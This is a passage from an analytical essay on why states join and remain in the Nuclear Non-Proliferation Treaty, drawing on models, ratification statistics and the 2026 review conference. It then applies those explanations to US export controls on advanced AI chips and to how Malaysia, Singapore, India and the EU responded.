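Iranian supporters of withdrawal argue that the treaty has damaged the security it was supposed to protect. In October 2026 Baghaei told reporters that Iran had kept its obligations since 1970 but had still suffered military attack and the assassination of its scientists (Sputnik's Persian service). In March Ebrahim Rezaei said that the treaty "has had no benefit for us", and in September members of parliament argued that staying would bring "nothing but losses" (John, 2026, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*). By November members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, had joined the calls to reconsider membership (Press TV, 2026, *Iran's NPT exit debate*).

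On this argument, inspections also helped the attackers by showing them what Iran had and where, and the board's finding came a day before the first strikes. Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that it was worried about the confidentiality of the agency's information, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Najafi said the same month that blaming Iran for the interrupted inspections reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

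Part of this complaint is fair. Members without nuclear weapons never obtained a binding promise of protection, not even the limited one Egypt sought in 1985, which would have covered inspected plants. One of the states that attacked Iran can also veto Security Council action. Baghaei's claim that Iran fully kept its obligations is much weaker, because the IAEA's board has found that it did not.

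Leaving earlier probably would not have kept Iran safe either. Israel and the United States attacked because of its nuclear programme, which would have alarmed them at least as much if Iran had been outside the treaty, with no inspectors to report on it. North Korea left and has not been attacked, but it has nuclear weapons, and Iran would have to survive the period between leaving and building a weapon.

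In Verdier's terms, two attacks have probably raised *z*, the value of a bomb to Iran, while the loss of its enrichment plants has raised *c*, the cost of building one. The penalty for leaving, *d*, has shrunk because Iran is already under UN sanctions and bombing has destroyed much of its nuclear industry. Much of the remaining penalty is the risk of another attack. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) judged that the American midterm elections had made a new full-scale attack less likely for now, which gives Tehran a reason to wait. If the attack came anyway, Iran would have much less to lose by leaving, so Mohsen Rezaei's threat to withdraw if hostilities resume is more credible than earlier threats.

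## What the membership record of all states shows

The nine countries discussed so far, from Mexico to Iran, are a small and unusual group, because historians mostly study NPT decisions whose outcome was in doubt. What persuaded West Germany or Egypt may have meant little to Norway or Botswana. Ratification dates exist for nearly every state, so political scientists can compare the governments that joined quickly with those that waited. Only one member has ever announced its withdrawal, so the evidence on staying comes instead from what members did when they had a reason to leave.

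### What it would take to win each state over

Verdier's condition for joining can be rearranged to give the smallest reward that will bring a state into the treaty:

*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*

Here *z* is the strength of the state's rivalry, *c* the cost of building a bomb and *d* the penalty for staying out. A state with *z* = 3, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1 needs a reward of 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so it joins without one. If its rivalry were twice as strong (*z* = 6), it would need a reward of 3.

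The superpowers can offer that reward through a treaty or through side deals, such as defence guarantees. They negotiate a treaty only once, but it gives every member the same terms. A side deal gives one state exactly what it needs, but they must negotiate each one separately. Suppose that five states have rivalries of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so that they need rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that each negotiation leaves the superpowers worse off by 2.

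| Approach | Rewards | Negotiations | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One treaty generous enough for all five | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Five separate deals | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A treaty worth 2 to everyone, plus side deals for the two strongest rivals | 13 | 6 | 19 |

The mixture gives away the least in total, although it gives the first state 2 for a promise it would have made for nothing. Verdier calls this excess the "agent surplus". His example is Saint Lucia, which would have joined even if it had been asked to pay. The surplus also explains why the treaty contains no promise of protection. A guarantee in the treaty would have gone to every member, including the many that would have joined without one, so the superpowers gave guarantees separately to the states that needed them.

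Winning over some states would take more than their renunciation is worth to the superpowers. If that value were 5, the state with a rivalry of 7 would stay outside, because winning it over would take 4 in rewards and 2 in negotiation. Verdier puts India in this position. India wanted disarmament in return for joining, and he argues that the superpowers could not provide it without weakening the nuclear guarantees that kept other states in the treaty. If he is right, the disarmament bargain conflicts with those guarantees, and an ally that relies on American weapons has a reason not to want Article VI carried out.

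A state could also join, take the reward and build a bomb in secret. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors miss it. When the reward is just large enough to bring a state in, the penalty for cheating has to be at least

*s* = (*z* − *c*) × *q* / (1 − *q*) + *d*

If inspectors miss half of all cheating, the state with a rivalry of 6 must expect a penalty of 4 + 1 = 5. If they miss three-quarters, it must expect 12 + 1 = 13. The penalty for cheating also has to rise with *d*, the penalty for staying out, because threats against outsiders bring in states that still want a bomb, and those members are the hardest to keep from cheating. South Korea fits this result closely. It joined the treaty under Canadian pressure, and its weapons programme ran for another twenty months.

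### What sped up ratification and what slowed it

Verdier tested the model on the ratification dates of 157 countries, leaving out the five nuclear-weapon states. By the end of his data, 151 of the 157 had ratified. He estimated how likely a state still outside the treaty was to ratify in a given year, and how much each circumstance raised or lowered that likelihood.

| Circumstance | Change in the yearly rate of ratification |
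| --- | --- |
| An enduring rivalry, with at least six military disputes in twenty years | 41 percent lower |
| A formal defence guarantee from a superpower | 71 percent higher |
| Membership of the Rio Pact, the defence treaty of the Americas | 57 percent lower |
| Income per person well above average | 35 percent lower |
| Population well above average | 23 percent lower |
| The years 1991 to 2002 | 131 percent higher |

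These figures describe how quickly states joined, since nearly all of them eventually did. If a typical state had a 10 percent chance of ratifying each year, half of such states would have joined after about seven years. At a 41 percent lower rate, this would take about eleven years, and at a 71 percent higher rate, about four.

The slower pace of states with rivals supports the model's central idea that a state with more to give up is harder to persuade to join. The effect of guarantees is harder to interpret because Verdier counted Soviet and American guarantees together. The Soviet allies in Europe joined early, but they were hardly free to refuse Moscow, so the 71 percent may partly reflect Soviet control. American allies such as West Germany and Japan, which had more choice, were much slower to join.

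Latin America is a clear exception. Members of the Rio Pact had an American guarantee, but the combined effect of the guarantee and pact membership put their rate about a quarter below that of states with no guarantee. Verdier's only explanation is the region's "love-hate relation" with the United States. The Treaty of Tlatelolco may also have made the NPT seem less urgent to many Latin American governments, because it already bound them to stay non-nuclear.

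Rich and populous countries joined more slowly, which Verdier interprets as a sign that they could more easily afford a bomb. But these countries were also more likely to have a nuclear industry, and West Germany and Italy spent years negotiating inspections of theirs.

The test modestly supports regional reciprocity. States joined somewhat faster when their neighbours had ratified, and powerful neighbours counted for more, but the result is weakly significant. Verdier sees this pattern in Western Europe and southern Africa. However, the Western European states joined at about the same time largely because of Euratom's shared inspection agreement.

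Growth in the treaty's total membership did not speed up joining. Verdier included this measure to test whether states give in to peer pressure as a norm spreads, and in some versions of the test, membership growth was associated with slower joining. This is evidence against a simple form of the status explanation, but governments may still have cared about the opinion of a few particular states, as Ukraine's did in the early 1990s.

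Verdier found that states ratified at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, which he attributes to suppliers relaxing their conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for thirteen years, its members disagreed over selling fuel plants, and Washington eased its pressure on India and Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ratifications rose in the early 1990s when the suppliers tightened their rules again, but the Cold War ended at the same time, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the rise the suppliers caused. Some suppliers were still setting conditions during the slack period, as Egypt's ratification in 1981 shows.

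### Whether an effective treaty attracts members

Kaplow used the same kind of membership data to test the argument that states join when the treaty looks effective, and found support for it. In this account, governments judge the treaty's effectiveness by how many states belong, how strict the inspections are, whether anyone punishes cheating and whether members have cooperated in the past. Kaplow found that a stricter NPT attracts more members, whereas many scholars of international organisations expect stricter treaties to attract fewer.

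Kaplow and Verdier disagree most clearly about total membership, which Kaplow counts among the signs that attract states but Verdier found to have no effect. The two studies may still be compatible, because Verdier considered the number of members by itself, while Kaplow combined it with inspections and enforcement. Both can explain the rise in membership in the 1990s, when several former holdouts joined and suppliers and inspectors became stricter.

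The timing of some decisions fits poorly with Kaplow's argument. India's test in 1974 convinced many officials that the treaty did not work, yet Italy, South Korea, West Germany and Japan all ratified it within the next twenty-five months. Accessions also accelerated after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, and most states that joined in the 1990s did so before the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. A defender of the argument could reply that suppliers and inspectors responded firmly to both events, and that governments judged the treaty by that response.

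Kaplow uses Australia and Switzerland as examples, but both cases could have other explanations. Switzerland, which had objected in 1967 to renouncing nuclear weapons forever, signed in 1969 and ratified in 1977. By then West Germany and Italy had ratified and the inspection rules were settled, which fits Kaplow's account, but nuclear suppliers had also become much stricter towards states outside the treaty. Australia signed in 1970 and ratified in January 1973, within two months of a change of government, so domestic politics probably influenced the timing.

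### Superpower collusion

Kaplow's argument leaves open who makes the treaty effective. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union did so together. Scholars had usually described the treaty either as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else or as a grand bargain that other states accepted freely. Coe and Vaynman combine the two views. They argue that most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will renounce the bomb if others do, but that a few want it regardless and the superpowers have to force them to comply.

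In this theory, coercion and voluntary compliance depend on each other. Suppose that the superpowers can coerce at most ten states out of a hundred. If ninety-five comply voluntarily, the superpowers can coerce the other five, and the ninety-five can trust that their neighbours will remain without nuclear weapons. If thirty want a bomb, the superpowers cannot stop them all, and some of the seventy willing states will reconsider. Such a regime can therefore survive a few determined cheats but fail quickly once there are too many.

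The superpowers also had to work together. If Washington alone had pressed its allies to give up the bomb, Moscow could have offered help to the resentful ones, and vice versa. Coe and Vaynman think both governments learned to cooperate from the trouble France and China caused them after acquiring nuclear weapons. They found support for the theory in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it.

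Several historians doubt parts of this account. In Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews, Leopoldo Nuti argues that Moscow's main concern was always West Germany and that the superpowers cooperated chiefly because each could now destroy the other. Nuti also cites Balazs Szalontai's research on Soviet policy towards India. A Soviet diplomat at the UN said that the treaty was "directed against" West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious tension. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test. Nixon privately advised Japan to take its time over ratification, which is equally hard to reconcile with a steady policy of enforcement.

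Julia Macdonald, another contributor, points out that the theory assumes two superpowers and does not address what one could achieve alone, or what would happen with three. Danny Bressler raises a related objection in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021), an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS. China, France, Argentina and Brazil joined after the Cold War, and the members made the treaty permanent in 1995, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. Collusion can help explain how the treaty began and how its sponsors protected it in its first twenty years, but it explains much less about the last thirty-five.

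### States that never wanted a bomb

All of these studies face the difficulty that members may rarely build a bomb because few leaders ever wanted one, as Hymans argues, and not because the treaty stopped them. Skeptics say that the treaty only "screens" states, attracting the ones that would have stayed non-nuclear anyway. Of thirteen statistical studies that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed in 2016, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

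Bressler's follow-up essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, describes three kinds of government that look identical in a list of members:

- A contented member never wanted a bomb and gains from joining.
- A reluctant member wanted one, joined under pressure and now finds inspectors in its way.
- A government that inherits membership may regret its predecessor's decision but cannot leave without revealing its plans.

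Researchers cannot learn which governments want a bomb by asking them, because a government that wants one has good reason to hide it. They also cannot rerun history without the treaty or assign membership at random, as a medical trial assigns a drug.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to get closer to such a trial. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, given its circumstances. They then paired observations of members with observations of non-members that were similar on this and other measures. A non-member with a dangerous neighbour and a strong industry would thus be compared with a member in a similar position, rather than with Saint Lucia. In the matched sample, non-members had an estimated 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14 percent for members.

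This large difference suggests that membership restrains at least some states. The method cannot match countries on a desire for nuclear weapons that their governments concealed, although Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. The dates of secret programmes are also uncertain, as disagreements over Sweden's and South Korea's show. Few countries have ever sought a bomb, so recoding two or three of them can change a finding.

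Verdier suggests that joining the treaty and giving up the bomb "can be viewed as one and the same", because similar circumstances predict both. This simplification is reasonable for most states, but not for South Korea.

Bressler's third kind of government helps explain why members stay, as Iran has so far. North Korea left in 2003, three years before its first test, accepting that withdrawal would reveal its plans. The treaty may also strengthen domestic groups that would lose from withdrawal, such as the operators of nuclear power stations that depend on foreign fuel.

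### The 2026 review conference

About 130 delegations met in New York in April and May 2026 for the treaty's eleventh review conference, where members could show how dissatisfied they were. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces had expired in February, China was expanding its arsenal, and two nuclear-armed states had recently bombed Iran. If broken promises of disarmament drove members out, these conditions would have made withdrawals more likely.

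The conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, circulated a short draft after ten days and revised it repeatedly. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final version dropped a call for a successor to the expired treaty, criticism of larger arsenals, and the statement that making the treaty permanent did not entitle any state to keep nuclear weapons permanently. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) blames the five nuclear-weapon states, which removed even a commitment to discuss disarmament urgently.

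Most of the other members were ready to accept this diluted text. It failed over one sentence saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on the sentence, Iran refused to be singled out, and Do withdrew the draft so that neither would have to veto it in public. Kimball, who runs an American arms control group, says Washington also kept out any condemnation of the attacks on inspected Iranian plants.

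It was the first time that three review conferences in a row had failed. The American delegate wondered whether delegates had witnessed "the end of the relevancy" of the review process. Yet no member left the treaty in response, and many praised it in their closing speeches. China's representative called it a cornerstone. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that if they neglected their own promises, they should not assume that others would keep theirs. More than fifty years of experience suggest that the other states will keep their promises for some time yet, but do not prove that they always will. The next conference is due in 2031.

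Horovitz and Schneider (2026), in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, attribute this resilience to the treaty's "strategic core", the expectation among states without nuclear weapons that their peers will also do without them, so that none falls dangerously behind. They argue that the promises on disarmament and civilian technology, which came later in the negotiations and dominate the conferences, matter less to governments' security. Members can therefore still want the assurance about their peers even when a conference fails.

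Horovitz and Schneider see a greater danger in governments that complain little about the treaty's inequality. The states now debating nuclear weapons are mainly American allies that fear Russia or China and doubt that Washington will defend them. Politicians in Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany have asked whether their countries might one day need nuclear options independent of the United States and France. France has begun nuclear consultations and joint exercises with nine European countries, including Britain and Poland. Horovitz and Schneider know of no ally that has decided to build a bomb, and they find no sign of technical preparations in the European states having this debate.

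States began to waver where their protection came into question, which fits the nuclear umbrella explanation. The pattern also counts against the disarmament bargain as a reason for staying, because Egypt, Indonesia and other critics of the nuclear powers have objected at the conferences for decades, but none has a serious movement to build a bomb.

Horovitz and Schneider's account fits less well with reciprocity. South Korea and Japan stayed in the treaty after North Korea left it and tested a bomb, and Egypt stayed although Israel never joined. One nuclear-armed rival has evidently not been enough to make a member leave if that member has other protection or little means of building a bomb. The expectation that most states will remain without nuclear weapons may matter more than the behaviour of any one neighbour, as Kaplow's theory also implies.

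### More than two great powers

The treaty has always depended on great powers that wanted it to work. Gibbons and Herzog (2022), in *Durable Institution Under Fire?*, name four things that have sustained it: wide membership, the ability to adapt, enforcement and fairness. They argue that a world with two superpowers, and later one, mostly supported all four. Now that Russia and China can resist the United States, Gibbons and Herzog see a real risk that all four will weaken.

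Enforcement is probably the most vulnerable of the four. In 2006 Russia and China supported the UN's order that Iran stop enriching uranium, but they reject the sanctions restored in 2025. Horovitz and Schneider also find that Moscow and Beijing have grown more tolerant of North Korea and Iran, while American policy has become less predictable, so a government under pressure may decide to wait until Washington loses interest. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that rivalry between the three powers is eroding the cooperation behind the treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the superpowers can coerce fewer states when they cooperate less, and the number of states that want a bomb may be rising.

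The importance of fairness is less certain. Gibbons and Herzog treat it as essential, whereas Horovitz and Schneider think that inequality polarises the treaty's conferences without threatening its survival. States have considered the treaty unfair since 1968 but have kept joining and staying, which supports Horovitz and Schneider's view. However, enforcement was strong for much of that time, and unfairness could matter more once outsiders face fewer penalties.

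### Whether membership counts as consent

Some critics object to treating each of the 191 memberships as a sign of agreement with the treaty. Craig and Ruzicka (2013) argue in *The Nonproliferation Complex* that the treaty became what leaders of states without the bomb had suspected, "a game rigged to keep them permanently subordinate". In their view, the Western institutes and foundations that promote non-proliferation found it easier to defend the treaty than to demand disarmament from the governments that funded them. If so, the apparent consensus owes a good deal to that funding.

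Pretorius and Sauer (2022), in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?*, make the argument more systematically, using the political theorist David Beetham's three tests of legitimate power. Those in power must follow the rules, and those subject to the rules must both share the beliefs that justify them and express consent through their actions. Ratification appears to meet the consent test, and Beetham accepts that consent creates obligations even if a state gives it for selfish reasons. But Pretorius and Sauer warn against taking silence for approval. A member may go along out of fear or habit, or because leaving would be too damaging, and they attribute the absence of a vote in 1995 to American pressure.

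Pretorius and Sauer also think that members have begun to withdraw their consent without leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the five nuclear-weapon states and most of their allies had refused to negotiate. They call this "a form of exit without exiting", because it rejected the nuclear powers' control over how and when disarmament happens.

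The vote for the ban treaty is good evidence that many members reject the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inequality, but poor evidence that they resent their own renunciation of nuclear weapons, because the ban treaty requires them to renounce the weapons again. They could have left that promise out, but instead they asked every state to make it. The membership record shows much more consent to forgoing nuclear weapons than to letting five states keep them.

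In *Nuclear Ethics* (1986), which Craig and Ruzicka discuss, the former American official Joseph Nye argued that this unequal arrangement could be morally acceptable on four conditions. The nuclear powers would have to keep their weapons only for self-defence, take special care to avoid using them, respect other states' independence and reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons over time. Nye thought that both wider possession and complete disarmament would make nuclear war more likely. Russia's nuclear threats during its invasion of Ukraine break at least the first and third conditions, so by Nye's standard the case for accepting the inequality has weakened.

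### Scoring the nine countries

The table below compares the nine countries against each explanation, with the two halves of the bargain in separate columns. In each cell, the first number is for joining and the second is for staying. A 2 means records or timing point to the explanation as a main reason, a 1 means it fits or contributed, and a 0 means there is little sign of it or the evidence is against it.

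The scores are judgments, and several are open to dispute. Sweden has no 2 for joining because Erlander's main reason, the fear that a bomb would attract a Soviet attack, fits none of the five explanations. It scores 1 for pressure partly because Bell and colleagues (2023) list it among the countries that American policy helped turn away from nuclear weapons, though the American offer of cheap fuel closed off only one route to a bomb. Egypt scores 2 for both peaceful use and pressure because it wanted reactors and the sellers made ratification a condition of sale. Ukraine's 2 for pressure covers both Western warnings and the payments that came with them.

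Iran has zeros for joining because it gave up too little in 1970 to need a reason. Most members probably resemble Iran in 1970, or Mexico, more than they resemble Italy or South Korea. A high score for pressure among these nine therefore shows what tended to matter when a government had something to lose, but it is weak evidence of how often pressure mattered across the whole membership.

| Country | Nuclear umbrella | Peaceful use | Disarmament | Regional reciprocity | Status norm | Pressure |
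| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mexico | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Sweden | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| West Germany | 1 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Italy | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 |
| Japan | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| South Korea | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
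| Egypt | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Ukraine | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Iran | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |

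## Which explanation predicts acceptance of unequal access to AI computing power

An unequal compute regime is any lasting arrangement under which some states may obtain or use advanced AI chips freely and others only within limits. It would require most states to give up more than the NPT did, because most governments never wanted a nuclear bomb but nearly all want computing power for AI. No treaty creates such a regime, but the United States has used export rules since October 2022 to decide who may buy the best chips, and the affected governments have had to respond.

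### Who makes the chips and who has them

Advanced AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of calculations at once. Companies install thousands of them in data centres to train AI models and run them for users. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2024) cites an estimate that fewer than one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip.

Very few firms can make these chips. Belfield notes that many steps in their production depend on a single company, and that these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A new competitor would have to match decades of investment worth trillions of dollars. Buyers cannot avoid this dependence by stockpiling, because new generations of chips make old ones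 uncompetitive within a few years or even months.

Ownership is almost as concentrated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites other researchers' figures, according to which the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and China about 15 percent, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else. Only 30 countries host a public cloud centre with AI processors. Much of this inequality comes from differences in money, electricity and technical skill, and would exist without export rules. The rules add to it by restricting which of the countries that can afford the processors may buy them.

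### The American rules since 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as an attempt to manage the terms on which AI spreads around the world. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips without a national limit, China, Russia and other states under US arms embargoes remained barred from buying them, and all other countries could buy them within limits.

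For most buyers in that limited group, the cap was 50,000 chips per country, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. A government could double its cap by reaching an agreement with Washington. The rule sorted states by Washington's opinion of each one, whereas the NPT sorted them by a cutoff date.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says the announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that a replacement might become part of the tariff negotiations then under way.

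Washington then dealt with governments one at a time. On 15 May the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, including protections against diverting American technology to others. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. In Verdier's terms, the United States had replaced one set of rules for everyone with side deals for the states it most wanted to win over.

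The side deals left a gap because Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent time on them in data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said a new rule, effective 19 November 2026, would stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

Under the rule, exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model introduced in 2022. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies.

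The second part requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government fears that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, although exporters must report the shipments. A qualifying American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one. The rule also formally ended the framework of January 2025.

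### How governments responded

In January 2025 the United States placed seventeen of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, in the limited group. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, expressed concern the same day. They wanted the whole EU to be able to buy without limits, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

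India was also in the limited group. It had rejected the NPT for decades as discriminatory, but responded to the chip limits by negotiating. In February 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed to cooperate on access to AI processors and to draw up a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India. The 2026 rule did not add India to the countries that need licences.

Malaysia had the most to lose from the 2026 rule. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of the year (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Bankers said about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stopped even before Washington published the rule (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

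On 18 November, a day before the rule took effect, the Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centre operators should comply. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that he called the chips strategic assets and said the rule would give investors clear direction. But he said Malaysia had seen no evidence that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips illegally. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. Malaysia was already investigating the local unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that denies helping anyone to evade the controls. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government was still asking Washington for the official requirements and planned to inform all 117 approved data centre projects once it had them.

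The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. On 1 December, he refused to accept any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The condition Anwar described concerns chips leaving Malaysia, whereas the published rule concerns chips going into its data centres, so the two governments may be negotiating about more than the rule. Anwar did not expect the condition to cause trouble, because Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its semiconductor and electronics industries.

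Singapore was quicker to offer help. Its government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The digital minister, Josephine Teo, said Singapore wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong added that the country could help the United States check how companies in Singapore used AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

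Brazil's government said less; Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that it was assessing the effects. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticized the rule for grouping Brazil with four Southeast Asian countries without explanation.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

All these rules came from one government. Belfield proposes a multilateral version. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety standards for the most advanced AI, monitor compliance and promote shared access to the benefits. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would promise not to export large quantities of the best chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant, much as Article III of the NPT restricts nuclear exports.

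To buy chips in large quantities, a state would have to regulate its leading AI developers according to the agency's standards and keep track of its chips. A state that lost access could regain it by complying. Belfield expects members to build the system in stages, first with a unique number for each chip and a registry, then with random audits, and later with features on the chips themselves, such as location checks.

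This would be fairer than the NPT in one respect, because any state could qualify and the leading AI states would follow the same standards as the rest. But the agreement lets members buy without promising that anyone will sell to them or lend them the money. Egypt's failed reactor tender of the 1980s shows that permission to buy can be of little use without those promises.

Belfield thinks that chip-making states would join for some of the reasons they support the current controls, including concern about China and their ties to the United States. Other states would join because they feared unsafe AI developed elsewhere or did not want a "compute haven", comparable to a tax haven, to undercut their own regulated companies. Once the agreement existed, Belfield argues, states would have an incentive to join to keep their access to chips, even if they had disagreed with it at first. He expects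 that the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia might resent limits, and that critics would call the division between states unfair, as they do with the NPT.

### The five explanations and the chip rules

Each explanation of NPT membership implies a different prediction about chips.

| Explanation | Who accepts limits first | At what price | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear umbrella | Allies that the United States defends | Firm protection and use of the ally's best AI | Until they stop trusting the ally |
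| Peaceful-use bargain | States that want chips and cannot make them | Assured supply | While members get better access than outsiders |
| Disarmament bargain | States that fear the leaders' computing power | Limits on the leaders | Until the leaders break them |
| Regional reciprocity | Rivals and neighbours, in groups | The same limits for the others | Until one of them gets more |
| Status norm | States that depend on a good name | Recognition as trustworthy | While outsiders are suspect |
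| Pressure | Dependent importers, soon after a new rule | Continued supply | Until they find another supplier |

**Nuclear umbrella.** American protection helps explain who enforces the rules. Belfield notes that Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan restrict their own exports partly because of their ties to the United States. All four were in the unrestricted group in 2025. But protection did not persuade allies to accept limits on their own purchases. Poland and Portugal belong to NATO, yet European officials objected to the caps, much as West Germany had objected to ranking below Britain and France. Malaysia, which has no American guarantee, told its companies to comply.

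The Emirati deal fits the peaceful-use bargain well, since the Emirates promised protections against diversion and gained chips they did not yet have. The January 2025 rule similarly offered a larger quota to governments that reached an agreement. Singapore's position also resembles the bargain, because it offered to help with inspections and asked for access. But Malaysia and Singapore are trying to keep access to chips they could previously buy without a licence, as Italy and Japan tried to keep their access to nuclear fuel, so for them the American rule is more a threat than an offer.

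The equivalent of the **disarmament bargain** would be a demand that the United States and China limit their own computing power. None of the governments described above made that demand in its response, so this explanation predicts almost nothing about them. It could matter more if governments came to fear the leading states' AI systems as they once feared nuclear arsenals.

**Regional reciprocity.** Malaysia's data centre region, Johor, lies across a narrow strait from Singapore and competes with it for investment. Malaysia and Singapore could each accept licences more easily knowing the other needed them too. But Washington listed both countries at once, so their similar responses do not show that either was waiting for the other. Anwar's condition for Malaysia's cooperation concerned Chinese investors, not what its neighbours did.

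**Status norm.** Singapore's statement about its reputation is the best evidence for this explanation. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) also saw reputational risks for the region in the new rule. But Singapore wants to avoid the disgrace of helping others evade controls. Owning many chips carries no disgrace, and Singapore wants to be trusted so that it can buy more of them. The wish for status also made governments resist, as when the European commissioners objected to the suggestion that part of the EU was a security risk.

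The pressure explanation predicts both the speed of Malaysia's response and its limits. Johari told companies to comply three days after BIS published the rule, and Anwar said he accepted it because there was no alternative. He refused to extend that acceptance to Chinese firms, which offer Malaysia investment that does not depend on Washington. Singapore and Malaysia also began cooperating with American checks while still studying the rule's details.

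Pressure is only part of the explanation. In January 2025 the United States limited chip exports to most of the world, then withdrew the limits four months later after its own industry and other governments protested. In both chips and nuclear technology, the supplier's companies lose sales when their government enforces a threat. A government that has seen the policy change three times in less than two years may also wait for the next change, as Italy and Japan did before 1974.

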